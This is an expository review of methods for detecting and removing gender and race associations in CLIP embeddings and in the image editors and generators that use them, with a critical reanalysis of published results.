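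## Finding and removing demographic associations in CLIP's embeddings

Researchers can look for demographic associations in CLIP by comparing its embeddings directly. This requires no generated images, so the choice of generator, edit strength or image judge cannot affect the result. Researchers can also try to reduce bias by removing an association from an embedding before it reaches the generator. They then have to check separately whether the images are less biased, because CLIP is only one part of the system.

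### Embedding association tests

An embedding association test measures whether one group of items is closer than another to some idea. Suppose the groups are portraits of men and portraits of women, and the test compares both with pictures of engineering (*A*) and pictures of caregiving (*B*). Each portrait *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*)

The averages run over all the engineering pictures *a* and all the caregiving pictures *b*. A positive score means that the portrait is closer to engineering. The effect size compares the two groups:

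*d* = [average *s* (men) − average *s* (women)] / standard deviation of *s* (all portraits)

If two men score 0.03 and 0.01 and two women score 0.01 and −0.01, the group averages differ by 0.02. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.014, so *d* is about 1.41, a large effect. To check whether chance could produce such a result, researchers can shuffle the portraits between the groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

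The effect size is relative to the spread of the scores, so it does not show how strongly CLIP influences an edit. In this example, a difference of only 0.02 in cosine similarity gives a large *d*. If all the scores were ten times as far apart, *d* would be the same, but a system that optimises the CLIP score could increase that score by ten times as much.

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, the paper that introduced Fair Diffusion, ran this test on CLIP's image encoder:

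| Groups of portraits | Ideas compared | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Science and arts | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Men and women | Engineering and caregiving | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| Men and women | Career and family | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| White men and Black women | Science and arts | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| White men and Black women | Engineering and caregiving | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| White men and Black women | Career and family | 0.99 | 0.1 |

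Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ethnicity amplifies the gender association. The effect sizes are larger in the lower half of the table, but the *p*-values are higher, which suggests that those tests used far fewer images. The last result isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level, although the paper describes all six as significant. The second set of portraits also changes gender and race together, so measuring the contribution of race would require comparing White women with Black women.

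Another problem with using these results to explain Stable Diffusion is that the test examined CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. The results are more relevant to StyleCLIP, which uses the image encoder to choose style channels.

Wolfe and Caliskan compared pictures with text, which is closer to how a prompt works. Their test, mentioned earlier, contrasted words such as "we" and "our" with words such as "they" and "others". CLIP associated White portraits with the first group of words more strongly than Latino portraits (effect size 0.45), but there was almost no difference between White and Black portraits (−0.01).

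They also tested single phrases. CLIP matched "a photo of someone who is patriotic" better with White portraits than with Asian (effect size 0.28), Black (0.52) or Latino portraits (0.62). It matched "a photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" better with Black portraits than with White ones (1.96). For SLIP, the similar model trained on Flickr pictures, White portraits were the better match (1.05). CLIP may have learned that web pages about racial equality tend to show Black people. Such an association can come from the topic of a page without reflecting a belief about the people in the pictures.

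The size of an association is also a poor guide to how a system will behave. Wolfe and Caliskan tested the phrase "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" on BLIP, the third model in their study. Compared with White portraits, the association was strongest for Black portraits (1.50), followed by Latino (1.38) and Asian portraits (1.03). They then asked a question-answering version of BLIP about each portrait, "Is this person an American?" It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. Based on the association test, Black people should have had the lowest figure. The two experiments used different versions of BLIP and different wording, but an auditor who tests CLIP's embeddings to predict how an image editor will behave faces the same difficulty, and those two systems differ much more.

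Effect sizes from different papers aren't always comparable either. Wolfe and Caliskan had groups of unequal size, so they divided by a standard deviation calculated within the groups. With the formula above and two groups of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2, but their version has no such limit, and one of their results for BLIP is 3.10.

### Faces halfway between two groups

Hypodescent, also known in the United States as the one-drop rule, is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the parent group with the lower social status. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP classifies faces this way.

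They used a version of StyleGAN to blend portraits of Asian, Black and Latino people into portraits of White people of the same gender. Each series had 21 pictures, in steps of 5%, and there were 1,000 series for each combination. CLIP then compared every picture with two labels, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person". The table shows how often it preferred the minority label:

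| Blend | Women, 50% White | Men, 50% White | Women, 75% White | Men, 75% White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White | 89.1% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White | 75.8% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Black–White | 69.7% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 10.8% |

CLIP clearly favoured the minority label for female faces. It preferred "Asian" for just over half of them even when they were three-quarters White. For male faces, the results at the midpoint are close to 50%, and only the Black–White series leans towards the minority label. Psychological studies of human viewers had found a stronger effect for male faces than for female faces.

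A face halfway between two latent codes may not look halfway between the two people, which makes the 50% mark less certain. However, StyleGAN's skew towards White faces would probably make the blends look whiter, which would reduce the effect found for women.

Wolfe and colleagues also compared the pictures with "a photo of a person". Across the pictures in each combination, scores for "person" correlated strongly with scores for "White person" (0.60 to 0.82) and much less with scores for the minority label (0.11 to 0.40). They conclude that White is CLIP's default race.

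These results don't show that steering a portrait towards "a person" would lighten it. In the Black–White series for men, the average scores for "person" and "White person" stayed nearly constant as the face changed from Black to White, and only the score for "Black person" fell. An editor that maximised the "person" score would have gained little by lightening the face. The two labels are similar in that their scores vary little with race. One possible reason is that captions rarely mention that someone is White, so CLIP has had little opportunity to learn what the word adds to "person".

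In another test, Wolfe and colleagues compared each picture with 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "sunrise", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "grief" and "prison". In the Black–White series, pictures that matched the "Black" label better tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. An audit of an image editor should therefore include prompts about mood and character as well as occupations, because a prompt such as "a happy person" might also lighten the person's face.

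### Ranking photographs by occupation

Tanjim and colleagues ranked stock photographs by their CLIP score for an occupation, using an average over 79 sentence templates. CLIP misranked female plumbers and farmers more often than male ones.

However, the samples were small. Tanjim and colleagues mention around 1,000 photographs for each profession in the main text, but their supplement lists only 1,067 for all 14 professions, with 540 for the gender comparison and 527 for the race comparison. These include 17 female and 20 male plumbers, four female security guards, four Black technical support workers and three White truck drivers. In a group of four, a change in one photograph's ranking moves the error rate by 25 percentage points.

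Even in the larger groups, a difference could easily be due to chance. If CLIP had misranked nine of the 17 female plumbers (53%) and six of the 20 male ones (30%), the margin of error on that 23-point difference would be about 31 points. The finding is therefore suggestive at best for any single occupation. A second image encoder gave similar results, but it was tested on the same photographs, so it doesn't increase the sample size.

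The photographs may also have differed in more than gender. The researchers found them by adding "Male" or "Female" to the occupation in a stock-photo search. A search for "female plumber" could return more posed portraits and fewer pictures of plumbers at work. They then cropped each photograph to the upper body, which could cut off tools. A fairer comparison would match the photographs for clothing, equipment and setting, or edit only the face and see whether the ranking changes.

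The attention maps were meant to show why CLIP ranked a photograph too low. They use Grad-CAM, which calculates how a small change in each feature of the image encoder's last convolutional layer would affect the score for the text. It weights the features by that effect and adds them up at each position, giving a coarse map of the regions that affect the score. Besides the plumbers and farmers, Tanjim and colleagues give examples for machine operators, truck drivers, software developers and technical support workers. They report that the maps for misranked pictures often highlighted the face.

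A highlighted face doesn't show that CLIP responded to gender, because the model may have responded to the expression, glasses or angle of the head. To check, an auditor could replace a woman's face with that of a man of the same age and expression, keep everything else the same, and compare the two CLIP scores.

### Ethnicity among CLIP's main directions

All these tests start with a category the researcher has chosen. *CLIP2StyleGAN* instead started by finding the directions along which CLIP's embeddings of faces vary most. It took CLIP's embeddings of the 70,000 portraits in Flickr-Faces-HQ, subtracted their average and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction with the largest variation in a set of points, then the direction with the largest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For each direction, the system then searched CLIP's vocabulary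 for words that matched the pictures at the far end.

The leading direction was about children and smiling, and the next about women. The next three all had labels such as "Korean", "Asian" and "Taiwanese". Lower-ranked directions in the top 20 were labelled "Arab" and "Latino" or "Jamaican" and "African". Much of the difference between portraits in CLIP's space is therefore related to ethnicity, at least for this collection of photographs.

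Occupations appeared in the same lists. One direction with Asian labels also had "Developer" and "Engineer", and in a repeat with faces generated by StyleGAN, "Programmer" appeared next to "Taiwanese" and "Japanese". The researchers removed offensive labels by hand, so the published lists understate the stereotypes. Deleting such a direction to remove ethnicity from an embedding could also remove some of the information that a prompt is about an engineer.

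### Removing a direction by projection

Projection is the simplest way to remove an association. Tanjim and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on word embeddings. It requires estimating the demographic subspace, the set of directions in CLIP's embedding space that encode gender or ethnicity.

For gender, they used ten pairs of words, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They first centred each pair by subtracting its average from both embeddings. If "she" had the embedding (0.6, 0.5) and "he" had (0.2, 0.5), the average would be (0.4, 0.5), and the centred embeddings would be (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0). This removes what the two words have in common and leaves only their difference. PCA then finds the directions that the differences share.

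Next, the method removes those directions from the embedding of the prompt. If *g*₁ to *g*ₖ are the directions and *t* is the embedding, then:

*t*′ = *t* − Σ [(*t* · *g*ᵢ) / ‖*g*ᵢ‖²] *g*ᵢ

Each term in the sum is the part of *t* that lies along one direction. Finally, the method divides *t*′ by its length so the result has length 1 again.

Everything depends on how well the word pairs capture the gender association in the prompt. Take a space with three dimensions and a prompt with the embedding *t* = (0.48, 0.64, 0.60). Suppose the word pairs give a gender direction of (1, 0, 0), but the direction that actually makes faces look more masculine is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Before the correction, the similarity between the prompt and the true direction is:

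0.48 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.768

Removing the estimated direction leaves (0, 0.64, 0.60), which becomes about (0, 0.730, 0.684) after rescaling. The similarity to the true direction is now 0.730 × 0.6, or about 0.438. More than half of the association remains, even though the estimated and true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

An association test based on the same word pairs would not detect this. It would measure the similarity to (1, 0, 0), which is exactly zero, so the projection would appear completely successful. Testing a projection method therefore requires different words from those used to build it, and preferably pictures.

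In the same example, suppose one of StyleCLIP's style channels adds a goatee and moves the picture's embedding exactly along the true direction. Correcting the text would lower the channel's relevance to the prompt from 0.768 to 0.438. If 0.438 is above the threshold β, StyleCLIP would still add the goatee, but it would be less pronounced at the same edit strength.

Rescaling also raises the third coordinate, which has nothing to do with gender in this example, from 0.60 to 0.684. If that coordinate represents a uniform, the edit will add the uniform more strongly, which is welcome. But if it represents lighter skin, correcting for gender will make the edit lighten the face more.

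Projection can also remove information the user wants. If the prompt is "a female carpenter", deleting the gender direction works against the request, so a system needs to detect such prompts and skip the projection.

### Why race is harder to isolate than gender

Tanjim and colleagues report that the leading gender direction explained more than 60% of the variation among the centred gender words. Ten pairs can differ in at most ten independent directions, so each direction would explain roughly 10% if the pairs had no common pattern. The race words had no comparable direction, which the researchers give as the reason projection worked poorly for race.

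Part of the explanation is geometric. Two categories differ along a single line, but three generally form a triangle, which spans two dimensions, and seven can span six. So even if the words for different races differed only in race, the differences between their embeddings wouldn't all lie along one direction.

The words are also less consistent than the gender pairs. Some of the triplets compare groups of people, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", while others compare places, such as "africa", "america" and "china". The researchers added 250 random pairs of names of people from different ethnic groups. The list of Asian Americans includes the economist Amartya Sen, and the list of Latino Americans includes the singer Jennifer Lopez. The difference between those two embeddings is partly about ethnicity, but also about gender, age, fame and occupation, and PCA does not distinguish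 the intended part from the rest. A direction estimated from such pairs could easily contain information about occupations, and removing it would then weaken the requested edit.

Tanjim and colleagues run PCA separately on the gender and race words and then join the two lists of directions. The projection formula is exact only if all the directions are perpendicular, and directions from separate analyses usually aren't. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0), the race direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the prompt is (1, 0). Subtracting the prompt's projections onto both directions gives (−0.64, −0.48), which is exactly opposite to the race direction, so the correction would replace one racial association with its reverse. Converting the joined list into perpendicular directions before subtracting would avoid this.

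### What projection did to edited portraits

Tanjim and colleagues applied projection to the three editing systems and 14 occupations described earlier. The table gives the average distance between the classifier's scores before and after the edit, first without and then with projection:

| System | Gender change | Race change | Age change | Occupation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.3007 → 0.2359 | 0.1092 → 0.1124 | 0.1382 → 0.1332 | 0.2033 → 0.1812 |
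| StyleCLIP, upper body | 0.2663 → 0.1691 | 0.1646 → 0.1498 | 0.1394 → 0.1278 | 0.2228 → 0.2133 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3505 → 0.2898 | 0.1942 → 0.1740 | 0.1252 → 0.1003 | 0.3463 → 0.1511 |

The best evidence for projection comes from the upper-body version of StyleCLIP, where gender change fell by more than a third and the occupation score fell by only 4%. Weakening the edits instead would probably have lowered the occupation score by more than 4%.

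In the face version, gender change fell by 22% and the occupation score by 11%. This result is harder to interpret because a weaker edit without projection might have reduced both by the same amount. The researchers could have tested this by lowering the edit strength α without projection until the occupation score reached 0.1812, then checking whether gender change also fell to about 0.236.

Race change in the face version rose by 3%, which is too small an increase to mean much without a margin of error, but there was clearly no improvement. For the prompt "Face of a software developer", the researchers tried removing the gender subspace, the race subspace and both together, but none of these fully restored the person's original skin tone.

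In InstructPix2Pix, projection mostly damaged the edit. The occupation score fell by 56%, while gender change fell by only 17% and race change by 10%. An edit that much weaker would probably change gender less anyway, so these figures aren't good evidence that projection reduced the bias. In one published example, the "plumber" prompt still changed the person's apparent gender.

InstructPix2Pix's results may have worsened more because the two systems use text differently. StyleCLIP's global directions method uses only the direction of the text embedding. InstructPix2Pix feeds the embedding to a network trained on unaltered embeddings, and a projected embedding may be unlike any in the training data.

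Projection also works only for the categories it was built for. StyleCLIP added glasses for the prompt "Face of an intellectual person" and a smile for "Face of a kind person". Tanjim and colleagues report that removing the gender and race subspaces didn't prevent this. They also developed a correction, covered in the next section, that adjusts the edited picture itself.

### Calibrating the projection with occupation pairs

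A 2023 method by Chuang and colleagues, later called DebiasVL, tries to improve the estimated direction. It takes prompts that mention a gender, finds the directions in which their embeddings differ, and projects these out. It then adjusts the projection using pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) describes the aim as giving both members of each pair the same embedding.

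This addresses the weakness in the three-dimensional example. If "male carpenter" and "female carpenter" differ along (0.8, 0.6, 0), then making them equal removes the part of the association that general words such as "she" and "he" missed. The method still depends on the choice of prompts, as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also points out. And if the two embeddings became equal, an image generator could no longer distinguish a request for a female carpenter from one for a male carpenter.

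Equal embeddings for "male doctor" and "female doctor" also don't guarantee balanced pictures of doctors. If most of the doctors in the generator's own training pictures were men, it may still draw men when the text no longer favours either gender.

Sambandham and Schön tested DebiasVL on two newer image generators, FLUX 1.0-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large. They report that their own method produced more diverse people and preserved the requested occupation better than DebiasVL did. They had to modify DebiasVL to run it on these generators, so the comparison may understate how well the original works on the models it was designed for.

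### From single dimensions to subspaces

Some methods remove or replace individual dimensions of the embedding instead of removing directions. CLIP-clip drops the dimensions that are most informative about gender, and the version that Zhao and colleagues tested drops 60. Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID) trains a classifier to recognise a demographic attribute and finds the 100 dimensions on which the classifier relies most. It then replaces their values with neutral ones, which are averages across pictures for which the classifier had low confidence.

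This approach fails in the three-dimensional example because deleting the first number removes only the direction (1, 0, 0), while the true direction is spread over the first two numbers. In CLIP's embeddings, an attribute can be spread over hundreds of numbers.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much information about gender and race remained after SFID replaced 100 of the 512 dimensions. A linear classifier identified gender correctly from the original embeddings in 94.7% of cases, and from the altered ones in 94.0%. For race, its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.9%.

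The important dimensions also overlapped. Of the top 100 dimensions for gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race, and 31 were among the top 100 for age. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20. Race and age shared 20, so that pair shows no sign of more overlap than chance, although the paper presents all three overlaps as evidence of severe entanglement. The important dimensions also varied between photo datasets. Only 40 of the top 100 for gender in FairFace were also in the top 100 for gender in FACET, a benchmark of people in 52 occupations.

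Subspace Projection Debiasing removes several directions from the embeddings, one at a time. For example, it trains a linear classifier to recognise gender and deletes the direction the classifier used. It then trains a new classifier on what is left, deletes that direction too, and repeats. Finally, it adds a neutral value along the deleted directions, which keeps the embeddings in a range that CLIP normally uses. This value cannot reveal anyone's gender because it is the same for every embedding.

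The table shows the accuracy of a new classifier after the method had removed one, five or ten directions for the attribute in question:

| Attribute | Original | 1 direction | 5 directions | 10 directions | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| Race | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Age | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

A single direction is nowhere near enough to capture even gender in CLIP's embeddings of photographs. One component explains most of the difference between gendered words, but those word pairs were short texts that differed in little except gender. The classifiers worked on photographs, where beards, hair, make-up and clothing can all reveal gender in different ways.

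Removing more directions can also remove information about other attributes. Taking out ten gender directions left the classifier's accuracy on race and age almost unchanged, but taking out ten age directions reduced its accuracy on race from 71% to 31% and on gender from 95% to 55%. Correcting for age could therefore remove much other information that matters in a portrait.

For image generation, Zhao and colleagues removed five directions and used prompts for 83 occupations, with ten images per prompt. They measured skew as the share of images that showed the more common gender, averaged over the occupations. They also counted how often the generator drew the wrong gender when the prompt specified one. The comparison includes two methods that rely on training: DeAR, which learns a correction to add to the embedding, and Prompt-Debias, which learns extra tokens to add to the prompt. These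 are the results for Stable Diffusion XL:

| Method | Skew with neutral prompts | Wrong gender when specified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.25% | 2.35% |
| CLIP-clip | 82.05% | 2.11% |
| SFID | 81.57% | 0.84% |
| Subspace projection | 78.66% | 0.78% |
| Prompt-Debias | 82.77% | 42.53% |
| DeAR | 99.88% | 44.64% |

Subspace projection did best, but the improvement was small. It reduced the average skew, the share of images showing the more common gender in each set of ten, from about 83% to 79%. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would have an average skew of about 62%, because ten images rarely split exactly five and five. Subspace projection removed roughly a fifth of the excess over that baseline. With CoDi, another generator, it reduced the skew from 84.94% to 81.20%, removing about a sixth of the excess. We can't tell from the skew whether male-dominated and female-dominated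 occupations improved equally.

The right-hand column suggests why the effect was limited. After subspace projection, the generator followed explicit requests for a man or a woman more reliably than before, so the text embeddings must still have carried plenty of information about gender. That helps users who specify a gender, but it also means that stereotypes can still affect the images.

DeAR is the clearest example of a method that reduces measured bias in CLIP's embeddings but makes it much worse in generated images. When Zhao and colleagues tested it with CLIP as a classifier, it narrowed the gap between demographic groups in how often CLIP assigned them to each occupation, from 11.60 to 10.37. When applied to Stable Diffusion XL, it made the generator draw almost exclusively one gender, even when the prompt asked for the other, a problem the classification results didn't reveal. DeAR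 was designed for image embeddings, and Zhao and colleagues used its default settings, so more careful tuning might have avoided the problem.

SFID, by contrast, left gender almost as easy to detect as before but reduced gender skew in an image search with CLIP from 0.172 to 0.074. Subspace projection removed far more information about gender but reduced the skew only slightly more, to 0.070. The amount of demographic information a method removes is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will improve a particular system.

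### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that tries to break an embedding down into features that are easier to separate. It expands the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, keeps only the few largest, and learns to reconstruct the original embedding from those. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something more specific.

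In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoders of several Stable Diffusion models. For the older models, the autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and 32 features could be active at a time. The training text came from 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations, each labelled male or female according to its pronouns.

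For each occupation, the method averages the features of the men's biographies and subtracts the average for the women's, which gives a gender direction specific to that occupation. When someone enters a prompt, it converts this direction back into CLIP's space and subtracts a small multiple of it from the representation of the occupation word. For an occupation outside the 28, it combines the directions of the most similar occupations among them.

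An occupation-specific direction can capture differences that the words "she" and "he" do not, such as how biographies describe male and female surgeons. But some of those differences may reflect the work these surgeons do. If more of the women than the men in the data were paediatric surgeons, the direction would include paediatrics.

The published formula always subtracts a male-minus-female difference, so it moves every occupation towards the women's average. This should reduce the imbalance for plumbers but worsen it for nurses, unless the user reverses the sign. Projection doesn't have this problem, because it removes the gender component in either direction. Separate results for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations would show whether the formula has this effect.

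Wu and colleagues report that their method reduced skew on Stable Diffusion XL by a little over 6%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images with the wrong gender for an explicit request fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. If each prompt produced ten images, that is a fall from 14 of 1,660 images to one, so there was little room for improvement. In their test, unmodified Stable Diffusion XL made no such mistakes, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of 2.35% for the same model with almost the same test. Because the baselines differ this much, it is risky to compare the two methods across papers.

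### Adding a direction instead of removing one

Embedding arithmetic doesn't try to make the text neutral. It adds a demographic attribute on purpose and varies which one it adds. To find the direction for "female", Sambandham and Schön take the embedding of an occupation with the word "female", subtract the embedding without it, and average the difference over ten occupations. The new embedding is then:

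*e*(new) = *e*(prompt) + α × *v*(attribute)

Here *v* is the averaged direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. The system stores 14 such directions, covering two genders, four races and their eight combinations. It picks one at random for each new image, and a user who wants equal numbers of men and women can set equal probabilities.

The directions for "male" and "female" were positively correlated, not simply opposites, apparently because both contain something like "this picture is about a person". This supports the centring step in projection, which removes whatever the two words share. Adding the directions for a race and a gender gave nearly the same result as a direction made for both together, with a cosine similarity above 0.87.

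Sambandham and Schön also measured how much steering it takes to switch the predominant gender in pictures of an occupation. On FLUX 1.0-Dev, pictures of carpenters switched from mostly male to mostly female at a strength of about 0.75, while pictures of nurses switched from female to male only at about 1.5. Neither occupation was among the ten used to calculate the directions. The strength at which the gender switches is a useful measure of association because, unlike an embedding test, it is based on the images the generator produces.

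Several vision-language models were used to check whether the pictures still showed a carpenter or a nurse. Their confidence in the occupation stayed stable as the gender changed and dropped sharply only at strengths above 3, so the method can change gender over a wide range of strengths without losing the occupation.

FLUX 1.0-Dev has two text encoders, CLIP and the language model T5. The researchers changed only the CLIP embedding, and this reversed the apparent gender of the people in the pictures even though T5 received the unaltered prompt. CLIP's text embedding therefore has a strong effect on apparent gender in this model.

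Of the methods that alter CLIP's embeddings, embedding arithmetic has the most direct evidence of changing who appears in the pictures, but it is the least suitable for editing portraits. Adding "female" to a random half of the edits would make some men look like women, the same kind of error as giving the woman in the carpenter example a goatee. Editing software could choose the direction that matches the person in the photograph, but it would first have to assign that person a gender and a race.

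## Keeping the person unchanged while making the edit

Removing gender from a text embedding does not make an editor preserve a particular face. Tanjim and colleagues therefore developed a second remedy, gradient-based debiasing, to undo changes to the face by comparing the edited picture with the original. It works on a finished edit and requires no retraining of CLIP or the generator.

### Correcting the edited picture

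In the carpenter example, StyleCLIP has already added the goatee when the correction begins. The correction starts from the latent code of that picture and repeats four steps:

1. Generate the picture from the current code.
2. Find the face with dlib, a software library that detects faces, and mask out everything else.
3. Compare the masked face with the original one, and compare the picture with the prompt.
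4. Work out how each number in the code affects the total loss, and adjust the code to lower it.

The total loss has three parts:

total loss = 5 × CLIP loss + 1 × identity loss + 1 × LPIPS loss

The CLIP loss, which preserves the requested edit, and the ArcFace identity loss are the same as in StyleCLIP's latent optimisation. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both pictures through an image-recognition network *F* and measures how far apart the resulting features are:

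LPIPS loss = ‖*F*(original) − *F*(edited)‖

ArcFace measures whether two faces appear to belong to the same person, while LPIPS measures how alike they look. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged face photographs, notes that ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and texture. An identity loss based on ArcFace might therefore let an edit lighten the person's skin, a change that LPIPS is more likely to penalise.

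The weights matter too. Suppose again that the goatee raises the CLIP score by 0.02 and lowers the ArcFace similarity by 0.30. Keeping it reduces the CLIP part of the loss by 5 × 0.02, or 0.10, but adds 0.30 to the identity part. The correction should therefore remove the goatee, even before adding the LPIPS term. Relative to the CLIP term, the identity loss has 40 times the weight it had in the earlier latent optimisation example.

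An apron that raises the CLIP score by 0.02 would stay, because it lies outside the mask and so adds no penalty. But much of the hair may also lie outside the mask, so the correction could restore a woman's face but leave her with a short haircut she didn't have before.

For StyleCLIP, Tanjim and colleagues adjusted the style channels directly, using 100 steps and a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) of 0.2. InstructPix2Pix has no comparable channels, so they adjusted the text conditioning, the numbers that pass the instruction to the network, using 50 steps and a learning rate of 0.001. The optimisation has to be run separately for each picture. At the speed reported for StyleCLIP's latent optimisation, 100 steps would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds on the same graphics card, far longer than a global-directions edit.

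### Results for the three systems

The test used the same 14 occupations and three systems as the test of projection. The table shows the average scores before and after the correction:

| System | Gender change | Race change | Age change | Occupation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.3007 → 0.1766 (−41%) | 0.1092 → 0.0846 (−23%) | 0.1382 → 0.0973 (−30%) | 0.2033 → 0.1561 (−23%) |
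| StyleCLIP, upper body | 0.2663 → 0.0905 (−66%) | 0.1646 → 0.0902 (−45%) | 0.1394 → 0.0705 (−49%) | 0.2228 → 0.1939 (−13%) |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3505 → 0.1262 (−64%) | 0.1942 → 0.1516 (−22%) | 0.1252 → 0.0896 (−28%) | 0.3463 → 0.2385 (−31%) |

The correction reduced all three kinds of demographic change in every system, including race change in the face version of StyleCLIP, which projection had not reduced. For InstructPix2Pix, the correction was clearly better than projection, with less than half the gender change and a higher occupation score (0.2385 against 0.1511). For StyleCLIP, the choice is less clear, because the correction preserved people better than projection but also weakened the edit more.

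The occupation score fell least for the upper-body version of StyleCLIP. This fits the mask's design, since the edit can change clothing and tools while the face stays the same. A face generator has little to change outside the mask.

Tanjim and colleagues play down the lower occupation scores, describing the occupation classifier as weak and judging from example pictures that the necessary changes survived. But if the classifier is that weak, its scores can't show whether an edit was lost or preserved. Part of the drop might be an improvement, if the classifier was biased by stereotypes and gave higher scores to edits that turned women into male plumbers. Human ratings of edit success would help settle this.

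### Would a weaker edit do as well?

Turning down the edit strength is a much simpler remedy, but it reduces edit success along with demographic change. Tanjim and colleagues ran StyleCLIP at α = 5 and InstructPix2Pix at *s*T = 7.5 and reported no comparison with weaker settings.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate of the occupation score for a weaker edit. The occupation classifier covers the 14 occupations in the test, so if its scores for each picture add up to 1, unedited pictures should average about 1/14, or 0.07, for the requested occupation. Suppose that weakening an edit reduces its gender change and its gain in occupation score by the same proportion. For the face version of StyleCLIP, lowering gender change from 0.3007 to 0.1766 would keep 59% of both. The occupation score would then be 0.07 plus 59% of the original gain of 0.13, or about 0.15.

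The same calculation for all three systems gives:

| System | Gender change | Estimated occupation score with a weaker edit | Measured occupation score with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.177 | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| StyleCLIP, upper body | 0.091 | 0.123 | 0.194 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.239 |

For the face version, the correction may be hardly better than lowering α, but for the other two systems it probably achieves something that a weaker edit would not. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of proportional change, which may well be wrong for a system like StyleCLIP, where different features can appear at different strengths. Running each editor at several strengths would measure this directly instead of estimating it, and would require no new methods.

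### Which losses do the work

Tanjim and colleagues also ran the correction with one of the preservation losses removed, using 10 new pictures per occupation. Each cell shows the gender change, followed by the occupation score:

| System | CLIP and identity | CLIP and LPIPS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.2329 / 0.1261 | 0.1661 / 0.1212 | 0.1183 / 0.1090 |
| StyleCLIP, upper body | 0.1434 / 0.2577 | 0.0736 / 0.2215 | 0.0712 / 0.2443 |
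| InstructPix2Pix | 0.0916 / 0.2156 | 0.4332 / 0.3060 | 0.0644 / 0.2192 |

In both versions of StyleCLIP, LPIPS preserved apparent gender better than the identity loss did. But in InstructPix2Pix, LPIPS without the identity loss left gender change at 0.4332, higher than the 0.3505 for uncorrected edits in the main test.

The CLIP loss may cause this. Unlike InstructPix2Pix itself, the correction is optimized to raise the CLIP score, with a weight of 5, so it could strengthen a stereotype unless another loss prevents it. The high occupation score of 0.3060 fits this explanation, but a run with only the two preservation losses would test it better.

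Tanjim and colleagues conclude that using all three losses gives the lowest demographic change for every attribute. This is true of StyleCLIP but not of InstructPix2Pix, where adding LPIPS to the other two losses raised race change from 0.1152 to 0.1467 and age change from 0.0732 to 0.0785. The best combination of losses therefore seems to depend on the editor.

Small differences in these figures may not mean much, because the same method, InstructPix2Pix with all three losses, had a gender change of 0.1262 in the main test and 0.0644 in this smaller one.

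Another experiment combined the correction with projection by using the debiased text embedding in the CLIP loss. For InstructPix2Pix, gender change fell from 0.0644 to 0.0073 and race change from 0.1467 to 0.0994, but the occupation score fell from 0.2192 to 0.1176. That last score is not far above the 0.07 estimated for unedited pictures, so much of the improvement may come from undoing the edit. For StyleCLIP, the debiased embedding lowered the occupation score and slightly increased gender change. Tanjim and colleagues recommend the original embedding in most cases.

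### Does the correction avoid demographic assumptions?

Projection requires lists of words for each gender and race, while the gradient-based correction needs only the original picture. Tanjim and colleagues present this as a way to avoid making assumptions about a person's gender or race. An editor using the correction would not have to decide whether someone is Latino or White before protecting their appearance.

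The correction can also deal with associations that nobody has listed, because any change to the face raises the loss. In the published examples, it works even for the prompts "intellectual person" and "kind person", where projection had failed.

However, the correction relies on ArcFace, and face-recognition networks are not equally accurate for everyone. A common measure is the false-match rate, the share of pairs of different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured this rate for one system on FairFace portraits. The rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times that of the median group, compared with 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.0 for Black faces and 0.3 for White faces. Women had 2.5 times the rate of men. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found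 a similar gap with ArcFace itself, with rates of about 3.3% to 4.3% for Black faces and 0.7% to 0.8% for White faces.

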